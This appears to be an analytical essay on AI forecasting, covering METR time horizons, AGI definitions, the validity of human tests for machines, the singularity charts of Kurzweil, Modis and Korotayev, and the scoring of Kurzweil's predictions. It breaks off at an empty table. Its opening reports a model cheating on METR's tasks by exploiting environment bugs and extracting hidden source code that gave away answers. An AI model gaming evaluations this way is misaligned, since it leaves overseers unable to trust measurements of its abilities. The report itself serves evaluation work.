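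In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different answers. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task did not allow. In one case it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The horizon depended on how METR counted these attempts:

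| Cheating attempts count as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Each of these rules has drawbacks. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task without cheating, so counting the attempt as a failure may underestimate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for a shortcut that may not exist in real work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, and the resulting interval runs from less than two working days to nearly six working years.

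The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, the choice of rule shifts the model's position on the trend by about a year and a half. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

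METR is also running out of tasks hard enough to test the best models. In January, METR (2026) reported that it had expanded its task set and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, with most results staying within the old margins of error. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the best models could do nearly all of the new tasks too. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* checked the data on 6 October, METR's page of horizons had no logged update after 8 May 2026. A forecaster can extend the trend line to predict when models will reach a one-month horizon, but METR could not currently confirm that a model had reached it.

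### A definition built from human tests

METR's tasks come mostly from a few technical fields, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of games. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that aims to cover the whole range of human thinking. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its test is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of data on how people's test scores vary together. The paper lists tasks for ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, and an AI that scores 100% counts as AGI.

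| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4, 2023 | GPT-5, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Extending the trend in these totals would give an unreliable forecast, because more than half of the missing points (23 of 43) are in storage, retrieval and speed, which did not improve at all. The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two models' releases. At that pace, the remaining 43 points would take another 42 months, until early 2029. Hendrycks and colleagues don't make this extrapolation, and say only that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

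They also warn that the total can mislead. A model that scored 90% overall but zero for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) goes further and treats general intelligence as adequate performance in every area, so that strengths can't make up for a serious weakness. If we multiplied the ten scores and took the tenth root, instead of adding them, GPT-5's total would be zero because it scored zero in at least one area.

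### Do human tests work on machines?

A deeper objection is to using human tests on AI at all. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) compare this to putting a heart monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot was dead. Test designers choose questions and interpret scores by studying how a particular group of people answers, so the scores may not mean the same thing outside that group.

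Psychologists check for this with a condition called measurement invariance. If X stands for someone's answers, ξ for the trait that the test is supposed to measure, and g for the group the person belongs to, the condition is

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

where F is the probability distribution of the answers. In other words, two test-takers with the same amount of the trait should be equally likely to give any set of answers, whichever group they belong to. Memory for digits shows how this could fail. People who can repeat a long string of digits backwards also tend to reason well, so psychologists include such tasks in intelligence tests. A very simple program can repeat a million digits backwards and can't reason at all.

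The correlation between machines' scores on different tests may also change over time. Krakauer analysed four benchmarks and found that one common factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024. For models released after September 2024, when companies introduced models that reason at length before answering, the figure was 64%. The two groups contain only eight and four models, so the result is preliminary. If it is confirmed, a trend on one benchmark has become less useful for predicting trends on the others.

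Test scores can be a poor guide to behaviour. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) cites a study by Jung and colleagues that ranked language models by their scores on psychological questionnaires and again by their behaviour in related tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions.

We can partly defend Hendrycks and colleagues by reading their list as a set of things that a well-educated adult can do. We can then check whether an AI can do them too, such as whether GPT-5 remembers a story from an earlier conversation, without a theory of human abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also credits the approach with a clearly stated human standard and a long history of test construction, but objects that the definition leaves open whether performing a task only when prompted is enough.

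The defence fails once someone uses the score to predict what an AI can do outside the list. As Reynolds points out, success in law, mathematics and coding is consistent with general ability, but equally consistent with narrower explanations. The system might do well only on short tasks, or only when the question contains all the necessary information. To find out, testers have to change these conditions, for example by giving the system longer tasks or making it find the information itself, rather than just add more subjects of the same kind.

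Developers can also prepare their systems for a known test. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet notes that programmers can solve the abstract form of an intelligence test and build the solution into the program. He wanted AI tests to measure how well a system acquires new skills, and ARC-AGI-3 follows this idea by using unfamiliar games. Hendrycks and colleagues try to prevent this kind of preparation by specifying tasks instead of a fixed set of questions and recommending that testers reword questions.

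### Why the dates range from 2028 to 2050

The choice of test explains much of the disagreement between published forecasts of AGI. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May and reported a median date of 2050 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

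| Forecast | What the AI has to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Pass a text-only Turing test, answer 90% of a set of common-sense language questions, reach the 75th percentile in the SAT mathematics exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and sound, assemble a complicated model car, average 90% on exam questions from many subjects, and solve 90% of a set of programming problems | 2032 |
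| Forecasting Research Institute | Outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |

Metaculus's two questions have about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters, probably including many of the same people, so most of the four-year difference comes from the criteria. The model car probably accounts for much of it, because it requires a robot with good hands. A list beside Barnett's question shows that in October 2025 Metaculus forecasters expected an AI to pass a "long, informed, adversarial Turing test" in May 2029, so they did not think the conversation alone would take until 2032.

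The 2028 date partly depends on when somebody runs the test. Metaculus's criteria for weakly general AI refer to the silver prize in the Loebner competition, a chatbot contest that no longer takes place. A model might have the required abilities for years before anyone demonstrates them all in one system.

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is much more demanding. Its human baseline is a very good professional, not an average student, and the AI has to beat that standard in every occupation. If abilities are as uneven as METR's and Hendrycks's results suggest, an AI could outperform most lawyers and programmers for a decade and still fail because of one occupation. The date is also conditional. The panel's median estimate was an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 is the median date if that happens. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore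 only about

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

This is approximate, because medians from a group of people don't multiply exactly, but it means the panel's unconditional midpoint is later than 2050.

Different people made the two forecasts, so the gap between 2032 and 2050 can't be attributed entirely to definitions. The panel may expect slower progress than Metaculus's users do. To separate the two causes, someone would have to ask both groups the same question. Until then, the gap doesn't measure how much the forecasters disagree about the speed of AI progress.

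### Moving the goalposts

Hendrycks and colleagues call AGI "a constantly moving goalpost" because the criteria for it shift as machines master tasks that once seemed to require human intelligence. The Turing test provides evidence of this. Turing imagined judges asking about chess and arithmetic, but interrogators now rarely do, and Jones and Bergen suggest that people have come to see social skills as the hardest thing for machines to imitate. ARC-AGI is on its third version, and ARC Prize is working on ideas for the next. If critics can always ask for a harder test, no forecast of human-level AI can come true.

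Their opponents reply that when a machine passes a test, this often shows that the test measured less than people thought. Before 1997, it was reasonable to suspect that a machine would need broad intelligence to beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue won without it, so on this view people were right to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence.

An objection that critics raise only after a machine has passed a test deserves more suspicion, though it can still be correct, as Deep Blue shows. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI, so it did not change its standard when it said the same about Astra. It also admits that it was wrong to expect, before the launch, that even AI systems that solved the games would need many more actions than people.

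Optimists sometimes insist on a harder test too. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy, had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil could have welcomed this as an early victory, but *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he found the chatbot lacking, published a transcript of his conversation with it, and expected a long period of dubious claims.

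Kurzweil could point to rules that he and Kapor had agreed on twelve years earlier. Under these rules, the two men can change the terms only if both agree and the terms prove inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to Turing's intentions. If a computer passes in 2028, Kapor will lose the bet, but he can still argue that two hours of text messages reveal less about intelligence than Kurzweil thinks.

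## Dating the singularity from the major events of history

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) also looks for a pattern in past events. His "Countdown to Singularity" chart plots major events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next event on his list. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step is a factor of ten. By his dates, two billion years passed between the origin of life and the first complex cells, but only fourteen between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points lie close to a straight line, which he takes as evidence that evolution and technology form one continuous acceleration.

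### From 302 dates to 28 milestones

Kurzweil chose the events on this chart himself. He argues that the line does not depend on his choice, and supports this with two more charts, one of fifteen lists from various sources and one of "canonical milestones". Both charts rely on the work of the physicist Theodore Modis.

Modis's first attempt was a list of 20 events from a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics said the choice could be biased, so he looked for other people's lists. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002) combines thirteen lists, including the Encyclopaedia Britannica's, the American Museum of Natural History's, one by the biochemist Paul Boyer, and Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which scales the history of the universe down to a single year. Modis added his own list as the thirteenth, partly because the other authors had neglected the twentieth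 century.

Together the lists contain 302 dates. Modis sorted them into time buckets that get longer towards the past, chosen so that each would contain one cluster of dates. He took the peak of each cluster as a milestone, which gave him 28 milestones from the big bang to 1995. The 1995 milestone represents the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

This procedure helps to produce the straight line, because buckets that lengthen steadily towards the past tend to give milestones that are further apart there, whatever the events are. The averaging also combines the Cambrian explosion, a burst of new animal groups, with the first land plants, trees, insects and reptiles in a single milestone at 430 million years ago. It dates the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs about ten million years too recently.

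### Why the line leads to the present

Suppose that each gap is a fixed share, k, of the time between the event and the present:

gap = k × years before the present

Taking logarithms gives

log(gap) = log k + log(years before the present)

which is a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. The gap shrinks to nothing only when the number of years before the present does. The line therefore leads to whatever year the chart's author counts back from, and its straightness gives no reason to prefer 2045.

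An invented example shows how little the plot depends on the year we count from. Its seven events happened 30,000, 10,000, 3,000, 1,000, 300, 100 and 30 years before 2000. The table shows the gap between each event and the next as a share of the time from the earlier event to the year we count from. If that share is constant, the line is perfectly straight.

| Event, years before 2000 | Years to next event | Share, counting from 1800 | From 2000 | From 2045 |
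|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 20,000 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 10,000 | 7,000 | 71% | 70% | 70% |
| 3,000 | 2,000 | 71% | 67% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 700 | 88% | 70% | 67% |
| 300 | 200 | gap not yet known | 67% | 58% |
| 100 | 70 | still in the future | 70% | 48% |

The shares vary more when we count from 1800 or 2045, but the difference would be hard to see on a chart where each grid line is ten times the last. A share of 48% instead of 70% moves a point by about a sixth of the space between two lines. Someone in 1800 would have drawn a line almost as straight as ours and concluded that change was about to become infinitely fast. The latest event on their list was in 1700, and the next was due about 70 years later, so it was already thirty years overdue in 1800 and did not come until 1900.

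In 2005 the blogger Kevin Drum raised the problem using Kurzweil's chart. Drum agreed that machines would become intelligent, but he noticed that the chart stopped about thirty years before the book came out. When he extended the line to the previous month, it implied that major inventions should by then be arriving about a week apart. He wrote that the singularity should therefore have been imminent rather than forty years away.

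The technology writer Kevin Kelly generalised the objection in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. Kelly argued that the same chart drawn in 1800 would have shown the singularity happening then. A chart drawn when the first cities appeared would have done the same. His argument holds exactly only if people in every period choose events in the same way, with the most detail for their own recent past. For a fixed list of events, it holds approximately, because the last few events fit some years slightly better than others.

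Kurzweil replied to Drum by email that nobody can validly extend a line on these axes, since a logarithmic scale of years before the present can't run into the future. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, his answer to Kelly, Kurzweil (2006) called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" and said the graphs were meant only to show past acceleration. He agreed that exponential growth looks the same at every point on the curve, but said its effects differ. When the Internet's forerunner grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 in a year, it mattered to a few thousand scientists. The growth from 10 million to 20 million looked identical on a chart but had far greater consequences.

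This is a good answer to Kelly, but it means the "Countdown" chart can't give a date for the singularity. The date of 2045 has to come from Kurzweil's other arguments, about the price of computing and the study of the brain. Kelly's objection does not rule out a sudden change in the future. When a reader pointed this out in 2026, after Kelly had reposted the essay, someone who appears to be Kelly replied and agreed.

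### How memory could produce the acceleration

People know more about recent events than about distant ones, and this alone might make history seem to speed up. Modis (2012) considers this possibility at the end of a later chapter, *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the Internet, and he wonders whether people a thousand years from now will know what either of them was. He concedes that fading memory would be enough to explain the whole pattern.

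He also has to assume that all his milestones are equally important. The formation of the Milky Way, the first flowering plants and the Internet each count as one milestone. A list-maker who sets a lower standard for recent events will find them closer together. If we removed the 1950 milestone (DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy) as less important than the others, the gap after 1900 would grow from 50 years to 95. The gap after the Industrial Revolution was 125 years, so most of the acceleration since then would disappear.

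The philosopher Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, used a different list to argue that innovation has slowed. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and computers. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen mainly the growth of information technology. His choice of inventions is as personal as Kurzweil's, but he gives one measure of what they did for people, which the milestone charts do not. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% during his grandmother's lifetime.

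### Do independent lists agree?

Kurzweil answers the charge of selection by arguing that fifteen lists show the same smooth acceleration. But two of the fifteen are Modis's own, from 2002 and 2003, and Modis later admitted that only twelve were independent. Boyer had sent him a list of events without dates, and Modis added the dates himself. He says that both this list and his own drew heavily on the other lists. Another list was a biology professor's assignment for a class.

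Only Sagan's list covers the whole period with dates, and it shows no acceleration in the last 4,800 years. It has an event every 400 or 500 years, apparently because Sagan picked one for each second of his calendar, and a second represents about 475 years. The Encyclopaedia Britannica's list also shows no acceleration between the first amphibians and the extinction of the dinosaurs, where the gaps between events mostly get longer (10, 20, 60, 50, 30, 60 and 74 million years). Modis himself found that major events came at a roughly constant rate for almost 800 million years, until about 20 million years ago. The acceleration is much clearer across the whole of history than within these periods.

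Better evidence comes from Alexander Panov, a Russian physicist who made a list of turning points without knowing about Modis's. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, compared the two lists. Panov used 30 sources, most of them Russian, and Modis used none of them. The lists have little in common for the period between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, yet they follow almost the same curve.

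This makes it unlikely that Modis or Kurzweil created the pattern by picking convenient events. But it doesn't rule out the effect of memory, because Russian and Western scholars both know more about recent centuries. They have also learned many of the same turning points, including the Cambrian explosion, stone tools, farming, writing and printing.

### Modis's S-curve

Modis was looking for a law of how complexity grows, and he needed a way to measure it. He defined a milestone's importance as

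importance = change in complexity × years until the next milestone

If every milestone is equally important, then

change in complexity = constant ÷ years until the next milestone

A shorter gap therefore means a bigger jump in complexity by definition, and no other information about complexity enters the calculation.

He then fitted two curves to these jumps, using the milestone's number instead of its date. With the exponential curve, each jump is about 2.1 times the one before, so each gap is 2.1 times shorter. With the logistic curve, or S-curve, total complexity C after milestone n is

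C = M ÷ (1 + e^(−a(n − n₀)))

where M is the final ceiling, a sets the steepness and n₀ is the midpoint, where growth is fastest. The best fit put the midpoint at milestone 27.89, or around 1990. If this is right, change has been slowing ever since.

The two curves fit the past almost equally well but give very different futures. These are the dates from Modis's 2012 chapter:

| Milestone | Exponential | S-curve |
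|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |

On the exponential curve, a new milestone would arrive every six days by 2022, and an infinite amount of change would follow within a year. Modis thought this absurd, and the S-curve also fitted slightly better, with a confidence level of 70% against 30% for the exponential. Each percentage is the chance that random scatter would produce a fit at least as poor if that curve were correct, so the data rule out neither curve. The percentages are not the odds of each curve being right, even though they happen to add up to 100%.

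The date of the peak is also uncertain. When Modis applied his method to another author's list of 13 events, he got a peak around 1860. He called this exceptionally good agreement, though also fortuitous. The 130-year difference is tiny compared with the age of the universe, but it matters to someone who wants to know whether change will slow down during their lifetime.

In a comment printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil replied that his thesis concerns only the capacity and price of information technology, in which a new technology takes over when the old one's S-curve flattens. He therefore dismissed Modis's examples of population growth and car accidents as irrelevant. By the same standard, most of the events on the "Countdown" chart, such as the emergence of reptiles and primates, are also irrelevant because they don't involve information technology.

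Modis later updated his forecast with about twenty more years of data and noted that none of the milestones the exponential curve predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018 had appeared. He suggested that the one due around 2033 might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) already counts AI as a milestone comparable to the Internet, at least eight years ahead of schedule. He uses 14 milestones since the domestication of fire, puts the peak "around our times" and expects the next milestone in about 2050 to 2052. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) writes that the rise may soon begin to slow.

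Modis's estimate of the peak has therefore moved from about 1990 to roughly the present in two decades. He changed his list of events, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but Kelly's complaint about the singularity seems to apply to the slowdown too.

### Korotayev's hyperbola

Korotayev took 27 of Modis's milestones, leaving out the big bang, and turned each gap into a rate, so that a gap of 100 years becomes 0.01 milestones per year. He found that the rate y in year t closely follows

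y = 2.054 ÷ (2029 − t)

This curve is a hyperbola that becomes infinite in 2029. It gives about one milestone per thousand years 2,000 years before that date, and about one per century in 1829, 200 years before it. Korotayev points out that Kurzweil was wrong to call the acceleration exponential, because exponential growth never becomes infinite on a particular date. Panov's list gives nearly the same equation, with 2027 in place of 2029.

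The hyperbola is another form of the straight line on Kurzweil's chart. Taking the reciprocal of its equation shows that each gap between events is about half the time remaining until 2029. Modis's exponential curve is similar, because gaps that keep shrinking by the same factor add up to a finite total, so the events also converge on a particular date.

Korotayev reports an R² of 0.999, so the equation accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the rate. But the gaps range from 45 years to six billion, and on logarithmic scales that wide, a curve can have an R² close to 1 even if it is far off on individual gaps. For example, the equation gives 1.07 million years for the gap after the first stone tools, but the list gives 1.65 million.

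We can also calculate an end date from each gap alone. If the gap is the remaining time divided by 2.054, the end date is the milestone's date plus 2.054 times the gap.

| Milestone | Gap, years | End date from this gap alone |
|---|---|---|
| First mammals, 210 million years ago | 71 million | 64 million years ago |
| First stone tools, 2.2 million years ago | 1.65 million | 1.2 million years from now |
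| Renaissance, 1461 | 314 | 2106 |
| Industrial Revolution, 1775 | 125 | 2032 |
| Modern physics, 1900 | 50 | 2003 |
| DNA and the transistor, 1950 | 45 | 2042 |

The billions of years of earlier history help establish the shape of the curve, but dating its end to within a century depends on the last few gaps between events, and Modis had to rely mainly on his own list for the twentieth century. The date also depends on the method. Panov calculated 2004 from his list, 23 years earlier than Korotayev's result from the same events. Another Russian researcher, Sergey Grinchenko, had calculated 1981.

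Korotayev interprets the 2029 date as a sign of a turning point after which change will slow down, not of an explosion, and he thinks the slowdown began some decades ago. His example is world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues showed that population growth since AD 1 had followed a hyperbola of the same form, which would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. In the early 1970s the population began to fall below the curve, and its growth has been slowing since.

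A curve that had worked for nearly two thousand years failed within about fifteen years of its publication, which is a strong reason not to take an infinite rate literally. The failure is weaker evidence that milestones are also becoming rarer. Korotayev's equation does not describe a slowdown, so evidence for one has to come from other data, and he cites studies of slowing economic and technological growth.

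Checking whether the milestones still fit the curve is harder than counting people. If we continue the equation from 1995, the next milestones are due in about 2012, 2020 and 2024. Someone who believes in the acceleration could cite the image classifier AlexNet for 2012 and GPT-3 for 2020. Modis would count them as parts of a single milestone, AI. Neither author gives a rule for deciding whether such events are one milestone or several.

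### Intelligence is on neither axis

Kurzweil says "order and complexity" are growing on these charts, but he measures neither. The charts show only the time between events. Modis calculates complexity, and Korotayev the rate of development, from those same intervals. To predict intelligent machines from shortening intervals, a forecaster needs a separate argument about what machines can do.

Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who popularised the idea of the singularity, made a similar point in his comment on Modis's chapter. He defined the singularity as the rise of superhuman intelligence through technology, so for him the critical question was how much computation and what software that would take. We can't work that out from the dates of events like the Cambrian explosion and the steam engine.

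Korotayev's end date of 2029 is also when Kurzweil predicts human-level AI, but the match doesn't make either date more likely. The equation uses only the dates of the milestones, so a list of floods and wars with the same dates would also give 2029.

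## Scoring the forecasts that have come due

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009 and 2019, so we can now check many of Kurzweil's predictions. People who have scored his record put his accuracy anywhere from 7% to 94%. They disagree about some of the facts, but most of the gap comes from which predictions they count and what they accept as a success.

### Choices that change the score

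A scorer first has to divide a book into separate statements. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. In a comment on *Assessing Kurzweil*, a volunteer grader marked the first part false and the second true. Kurzweil is therefore half right if the passage counts as two predictions, and wrong if it counts as one.

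Dividing a passage into separate statements can also lower a score. If three statements depend on a fourth that turns out to be false, the forecaster gets four failures for one mistake. Similarly, someone who correctly expects faster chips can raise their score by making separate predictions about laptops and supercomputers. A hundred statements are therefore much weaker evidence than a hundred independent forecasts.

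Scorers also need a rule for predictions that come true late. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised volunteers to grade the book's predictions for both years. For 2009, he let them accept any prediction that was true by 2011. For 2019, he asked them to judge that year alone because the pandemic had just changed daily life (*Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, 2020). Lockdowns, rather than better technology, had moved many classes and meetings online, as Kurzweil had predicted for 2019.

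Vague wording can make even careful judges disagree. Armstrong's volunteers, who rated claims from 1 (true) to 5 (false), disagreed most about the claim that computing would be so widespread that "a student's not having a computer is rarely an issue". Their answers had a standard deviation of 1.7, close to the maximum of 2, which would occur if half answered 1 and half answered 5. They may have had different students in mind, or different ideas of "rarely".

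Scores also depend on who judges the forecasts. One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggests that volunteers may not know how far the latest technology has spread, while Kurzweil may overestimate its spread. If both are true, the score Kurzweil gives himself will be too high and the volunteers' score too low.

Finally, the percentage of predictions that came true doesn't show how hard they were to make. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against claims that were unlikely to come true. His record shows good judgement, but readers would learn little from it about what the world will look like in twenty years. A fairer test would be to ask ordinary people which parts of a forecast they believe when it is published, and later check whether the forecaster did better. Nobody organised this in 1999, though one reader remembered marking agreement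 and disagreement in the margins of Kurzweil's book in high school and offered to look for the copy.

### Two verdicts on 2009

Kurzweil counted 108 predictions in the 1999 book and judged 89 "entirely correct" by the end of 2009. He called another 13 "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years, which brings the total to 102, or 94%. In a later count of 147 predictions from the 1990s onwards, 115 were correct and 12 essentially correct, which gives his often-quoted score of 86%. Without the essentially correct predictions, the two scores fall to 82% and 78%.

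Armstrong's nine volunteers were much less generous. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, divided the book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and collected 531 judgements:

| Judgement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Cannot decide | 58 | 11% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
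| False | 172 | 32% |

Kurzweil was at least partly right in 43% of the judgements (published as 42%, from adding rounded shares) and at least partly wrong in 46%. A second group, on the volunteering website Youtopia, rated him 30% right and 57% wrong. Armstrong and his colleagues trust the second result less because the work was not blinded or randomised.

The main assessment has weaknesses too. It relied on only nine volunteers, and each statement received about three judgements on average. One volunteer graded all 172 statements and supplied nearly a third of the judgements. Giving every volunteer equal weight changed the shares by only about one percentage point, so the result doesn't depend on that person.

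Armstrong and colleagues call 42% impressive because many of the statements were specific. Kurzweil predicted, for example, that people would combine unused computing power on the Internet into virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the result supports his model of exponential progress in computing, but that he makes poor use of feedback, since he overrates his own record. Their criticism of his self-assessment is better supported than their praise for the model, because we can't tell how much the model contributed without knowing how many of the same statements an informed reader would have got right in 1999.

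### Rennie's complaint about loopholes

John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010) that most of Kurzweil's predictions have "so many loopholes that they border on the unfalsifiable". His main example is a February 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that by 2010 computers would disappear, becoming so small that people would wear them in their clothing, and that images would go straight to the retina.

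Taken literally, this prediction was wrong. Kurzweil could say he meant that computing would spread from desktop machines to phones and tablets, which did happen. But Rennie points out that smartphones and pocket computers were already on sale when Kurzweil gave the talk. On this looser reading, the prediction was largely true when he made it, so he deserves little credit for it.

Kurzweil had already answered similar criticism from the blogger Michael Anissimov, who listed seven predictions for 2009 that seemed to have failed. Kurzweil objected to singling out seven of 108 predictions and said that reviews should avoid "myopic interpretations" of his words and of current technology. He also defended some of the seven individually. He had predicted eyeglasses with built-in displays, and said that some existed and he had never claimed they would be common. He had also predicted that three-dimensional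 chips would be in common use, and said that many or most new chips were already three-dimensional.

The defence of the eyeglasses prediction fits his wording, but on that reading he predicted very little, since some pilots already used head-mounted displays in 1999. The defence of the chip prediction depends on a factual claim, and the evidence is against it. A 2008 market survey projected that three-dimensional chips would make up about a quarter of the memory market by 2015, but only about 6% of the rest of the chip market.

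Rennie's broader complaint is that Kurzweil rejects literal readings of his predictions when they make him wrong, but relies on his exact words when they make him right. A scorer can prevent this by choosing one reading before looking at the outcome and keeping to it.

### The 2019 results

Kurzweil did worse on his twenty-year forecasts than on his forecasts for 2009. Armstrong divided the twenty-year forecasts into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgements of them. In about 12% of these, the statement was rated "true", in 12% "weakly true", in 10% "cannot decide", in 15% "weakly false" and in 50% "false". The share judged at least partly right fell from 43% for 2009 to about 24%, and the share judged at least partly wrong rose from 46% to about 65%.

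Some of this drop may come from the rules, which gave only the 2009 predictions two extra years to come true. The volunteers and the kinds of statements also differed. But the extra time probably can't explain all of the drop, since half of the judgements were "false". The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements, all of which they called false. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* also notes how badly Kurzweil's forecasts about virtual reality did.

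### Grading the predictions as written

The lowest score comes from Dan Luu, a software engineer who reviewed the records of several well-known futurists in 2022. He used a Wikipedia list that one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited in support of the 86% figure. The list includes forecasts from several books, for dates between 1985 and 2019. Luu counted 4 of 59 as correct, or 7%. Including a few borderline cases would make it 7 of 62, or 11%.

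Luu graded predictions as written. If a prediction joined several claims with "and", every one had to be true, and a near miss counted as a miss. For example, Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked this wrong because only book-sized computers had arrived. He left out predictions that were too vague to judge.

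Luu's literal approach sometimes helped Kurzweil. He accepted the prediction that people could give their computers spoken commands in 2009, although spoken commands worked badly and he thought Kurzweil had meant something much more ambitious. He also accepted the prediction that translation software would be much better in 2019 than in 1999, but called it almost meaningless. He noted that the correct predictions tended to be boring, such as the prediction that the world economy would not collapse.

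| Scorer | Predictions | Right | Undecided | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108, for 2009 | 94% | none | 6% |
| Kurzweil, later count | 147, various dates | 86% | none | 14% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172, for 2009 | 43% | 11% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | for 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105, for 2019 | 24% | 10% | 65% |
| Luu | 59, various dates | 7% | left out | 93% |

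Luu also objects to adding up all the volunteers' judgements. He instead averaged the scores for each 2019 statement and found that 3 of 105 rounded to "true" and 32 averaged 4.5 or higher, which he counts as "false". His method lowers both the share of clearly true statements, from 12% to 3%, and the share of clearly false ones, from 50% to 30%.

Neither method gives the share of predictions that came true. The pooled 12% tells us how often a volunteer answered "true". An average, on the other hand, turns disagreement into a middling score. If two-thirds of the volunteers answer 1 and the rest answer 5, the average is

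(2 × 1 + 5) ÷ 3 ≈ 2.3

which rounds to "weakly true", although nobody gave that answer. Luu's other objection, that volunteers skipped statements, matters more for 2009. For 2019, 24 of the 34 volunteers graded everything. Readers who distrust both totals can look up single statements in *Kurzweil’s predictions’ individual scores*, which gives the average, the spread and the share of undecided answers for each.

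Kurzweil's central hardware forecast was that a $4,000 device would match the brain's 20 quadrillion calculations per second. Luu grades it "undefined" because he thinks raw operations per second are nearly worthless as a measure of computer performance. That is a good reason to doubt that the milestone matters, but we can still check the forecast if we specify which operations and prices we are counting. At the V100's 2020 price, $4,000 bought only about a five-hundredth of Kurzweil's figure, so the forecast was false by that measure.

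### Was he right but early?

Some of Kurzweil's defenders say that he predicts the right things too soon. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* mentions a suggestion that most of his forecasts for 2009 had come true by 2019, and proposes grading the 2019 forecasts again in 2029 and 2039. The two years correspond to different versions of the defence. If Kurzweil is always ten years early, then

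actual date = predicted date + 10

If progress is only half as fast as he expects, then

actual date = year of writing + 2 × (predicted date − year of writing)

Both formulas give 2019 for a 1999 prediction about 2009, so we can't use success in 2019 to determine which is right. For a 1999 prediction about 2019, the first gives 2029 and the second gives 2039. For his 2029 forecasts, the first gives 2039 and the second gives 2059. Anyone who uses the defence to predict what comes next therefore has to choose between them.

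A few predictions can already be compared with the world in 2026:

| Prediction and year of writing | Kurzweil's date | Ten years late | Half as fast | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
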